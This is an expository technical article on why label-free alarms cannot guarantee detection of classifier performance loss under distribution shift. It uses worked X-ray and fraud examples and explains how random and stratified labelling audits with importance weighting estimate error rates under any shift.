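A label-free alarm for performance loss can be guaranteed only if its developer assumes something about the distribution shift that unlabelled data can't confirm. Garg and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy by counting confident predictions.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a developer who knows the exact source distribution of inputs and labels and the exact distribution of deployment inputs. Even this developer can calculate the deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, determine the deployment P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input.

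The first direction of the proof is that P(X) and P(Y | X) together determine a classifier's error rate, which is the chance that the label differs from the prediction, averaged over all inputs. For the converse, suppose two different versions of P(Y | X) fit everything the developer knows. A classifier could predict "negative" wherever the first version makes a positive label more likely than the second does, and "positive" wherever the first makes it less likely. Its error rate would be higher under the first version, even though the inputs are identical under both.

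Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for prediction sets that must cover every class.

### The same inputs with two error rates

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Half of the source patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 90 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. The classifier is therefore wrong on 15 percent of source cases, and 55 percent of source images show a shadow. In deployment, the share of images with a shadow falls to 27 percent.

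Pure prevalence shift could explain the fall. If π is the new share of ill patients, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27, which gives π = 0.10. Pure covariate shift could explain it equally well. In that case, 82 percent of patients with a shadow and 11 percent of those without one still have pneumonia, as in the source data. The table shows 1,000 deployment patients under each explanation.

| | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift |
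| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow, pneumonia (correct) | 90 | 221 |
| Shadow, no pneumonia (wrong) | 180 | 49 |
| No shadow, pneumonia (wrong) | 10 | 81 |
| No shadow, no pneumonia (correct) | 720 | 649 |
| Error rate | 19% | 13% |

The error rate has risen by four points under prevalence shift and fallen by two under covariate shift. But every score computed from the images has the same distribution in both cases, whether it is confidence, distance from the source data or disagreement among a hundred networks. An alarm with a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss under prevalence shift therefore also has a 90 percent chance of giving a false alarm under covariate shift.

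Average confidence estimates accuracy correctly in only one of the two cases. If the classifier is calibrated on source data, its confidence is 0.82 for images with a shadow and 0.89 for the rest. The average rises from 0.85 to 0.87, which matches the accuracy under covariate shift, but under prevalence shift accuracy falls to 0.81.

A developer who knew the kind of shift could calculate the error rate exactly. Under covariate shift, importance weighting gives 13 percent. Under prevalence shift, the equation above gives the new prevalence, and the error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 19 percent. A hospital could use the same equation to estimate the prevalence it needs to correct precision errors like those seen on chest X-rays. But a developer who used the wrong formula would misestimate the error rate by six percentage points and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

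Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prevalence shift. In this example, prevalence shift could only produce a share of shadows between 20 and 90 percent, so a share of 95 percent would rule it out. But the data can't confirm it, because covariate shift can explain the same inputs whenever the source data contain every kind of input seen in deployment.

A weaker assumption than covariate shift can guarantee a range for the error rate, but not a single value. If the probability of pneumonia has changed by at most five points, both for patients with a shadow and for patients without one, the error rate must be within five points of the covariate-shift estimate of 13 percent, so between 8 and 18 percent. The developer still needs outside evidence for the five-point limit, such as knowledge that diagnostic rules have not changed.

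### What each alarm assumes

No alarm in this table can detect pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that any statistic computed from the inputs alone then keeps the same distribution too. The last column lists other ways each alarm can fail.

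| Alarm or estimate | What must hold for it to follow error | Other shifts that defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | Calibration holds on deployment data | Sharp images of new subtypes |
| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence is the same as on source data | New subtypes, severe noise |
| ATC | Correct predictions below the threshold still balance mistakes above it | Prevalence shift, unseen subpopulations |
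| Importance weighting | Pure covariate shift, with source data covering the new inputs | Prevalence shift, new kinds of input |
| Ensemble disagreement | The models make different mistakes | Inputs on which every model makes the same mistake |
| Models trained to disagree | The search includes a model that exposes the deployed model's errors | Errors no such model can expose; harmless shifts can also trigger an alarm |
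| Out-of-distribution distance | Unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong | A harmless new scanner, familiar-looking new subtypes |
| Size of conformal prediction sets | Predicted probabilities spread out as errors increase | Confident errors |
| Test martingale on inputs or entropy | Only harmful shifts change the score | Any harmless change that alters the score |
| Sequential test on predicted errors | Extra flags on correct predictions do not outnumber unflagged mistakes | Harmless blur that lowers confidence |

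Few methods have a long record of success, which could partly make up for an unproven assumption. Of the 78 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested label-free signals on about 590,000 online transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days. For each of the next five 30-day periods, he computed a single score from changes in the input features, the model's scores and its uncertainty, and from records of how complete and recent the labels were. He then altered the data in three ways. For each alteration, the table shows how many periods the combined score flagged and the model's F1 score, which combines precision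 and recall, in the last period. Without alteration, that F1 score was 0.142.

| Alteration | Periods flagged | F1 in the last period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise added to three features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The zero was inevitable, and the perfect results are less impressive than they look. A period counted as flagged if its combined score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same period without the alteration, but a real operator has no unaltered copy to compare with. In the first period, F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, so flagging that period was a false alarm for performance loss.

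Solozobov did not test disagreement, but he warns that a second model trained on the same biased data will keep agreeing with the first. If customers never noticed one type of fraud, for example, the training records label it legitimate and both models will learn to approve it. He still rates disagreement as moderately able to detect concept shift. Disagreement between two fixed models can't detect pure concept shift, but a second model could reveal the change if its developer retrained it on newer labels.

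Some of the signals Solozobov proposes use evidence from outside the model's inputs, so the impossibility result does not fully apply to them. Customer complaints and staff overrides depend partly on whether predictions were right, although a change of policy or staffing can also affect them. Early outcomes are more direct evidence, but they can mislead if reporting speed changes. If customers usually report 60 percent of frauds within ten days, 30 early reports suggest 50 frauds in total. But if customers now report 75 percent in that time, the true total is only 40.

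Even a test that uses labels can miss a large shift, though the shift may be harmless. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated predicting a number Y from a number X, where Y was on average half of X. He moved the average of X from 0 to 20 and the average of Y from 0 to 10, so the new data did not overlap the old. A conformal test martingale did not detect the shift because the relationship between X and Y had not changed. The prediction intervals remained valid and grew no wider. When he instead moved both averages to 2, which broke the relationship, the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵.

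### Labelling a small random sample

The practical answer is to label some deployment cases. If a hospital chooses them at random, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate under any shift, including concept shift. The number of labels needed for a 95 percent margin of ±E is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected error rate. For an error rate near 15 percent and a margin of five points, n is 196. A margin of three points takes about 540 labels, and two points takes about 1,200.

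Recall is harder to estimate because it is measured only on ill patients. If 10 percent of patients are ill, 196 random cases will include about 20 of them, and an estimated recall of 90 percent will have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. An audit also can't produce labels before the outcome happens. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* simulated a decline that no label-free monitor reliably signalled. A check on true outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately, but several days late if they were delayed by a week.

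How often to audit depends on how long the hospital can tolerate an unnoticed loss of performance. Solozobov suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, but this figure follows from a rate he chose for how quickly old labels lose their value, not from evidence about how quickly models fail.

### Using alarms to direct extra labelling

An alarm can determine when a hospital labels more cases. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a system that requests more labels when label-free signals change, but always draws them at random from a recent window of cases. It then calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

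upper limit = error rate on labelled cases + allowance for sampling error

If the upper limit on the error rate exceeds the highest rate the operator will accept, the system hands cases to people and may retrain the model or restore an earlier version. With a chosen probability, the limit stays above the true error rate at every check. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift because the labelled cases are a random sample of the window. In simulated streams, including one built from Camelyon17, the researchers report almost no periods of unsafe operation.

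The guarantee requires more labels than an ordinary estimate. Suppose a hospital finds a 15 percent error rate in 196 labeled cases and accepts at most 20 percent. For a single check at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 8.7 points, so the upper limit is 23.7 percent and the system must stop relying on the model. At the same error rate, the hospital would need about 600 labels to lower the limit to 20 percent, and somewhat more to keep it valid over repeated checks.

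A hospital can also use the scores to choose which cases to label. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 45 percent of the 2,000 X-rays with low confidence and 7.5 percent of the other 8,000, for an overall error rate of 15 percent. If the hospital labels 47 from the first group and 101 from the second, then weights the two error rates by group size, it gets the same five-point margin with 148 labels instead of 196.

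More generally, each case can have its own chance of selection, πᵢ. The hospital corrects for the unequal chances by dividing each mistake by that chance:

estimated error = (1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled cases

Here N is the number of cases in the batch, and eᵢ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A mistake with a one-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 mistakes.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined this weighting with a division into groups. They measured the gain as the average squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the method being tested. The gain was about 9 with 100 labels on handwritten digits, where the model was wrong on 1 percent of images, but only 1.42 with 500 labels on credit defaults, where it was wrong on 19 percent. With 50 labels on breast-cancer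 data, weighting by a poorly chosen score was slightly worse than random sampling (a gain of 0.92), but adding the groups raised the gain to 1.65. These were ordinary test sets, so the gains could be smaller after a shift that makes confidence less useful for finding mistakes.

A good second model can further reduce the number of labels needed by making the estimate more precise. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) use the second model's predictions as rough labels for the whole batch, then adjust the estimate for how much the labelled cases differ from the batch on those rough labels. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second model is poor, as long as the strength of the adjustment is fixed in advance, but a poor model can make the estimate less precise.

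All these weighted estimates require every case to have some chance of selection. If a case has no chance, its mistakes can never enter the sum, and no weight can correct for that. Very small chances also cause trouble, because one rare mistake can dominate the estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore mix their targeted selection with a small share ε of purely random selection:

chance of being picked next = (1 − ε) × targeted chance + ε / number of cases left

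With ε = 0.1, every remaining case has at least a tenth of the chance it would have under plain random selection.

The random part also detects failures the alarm misses. Suppose a new subtype of pneumonia leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged but raises the error rate in the high-confidence group from 7.5 to 15 percent, and the overall error rate from 15 to 21 percent. An audit of only low-confidence X-rays would still find mistakes in 45 percent of them.
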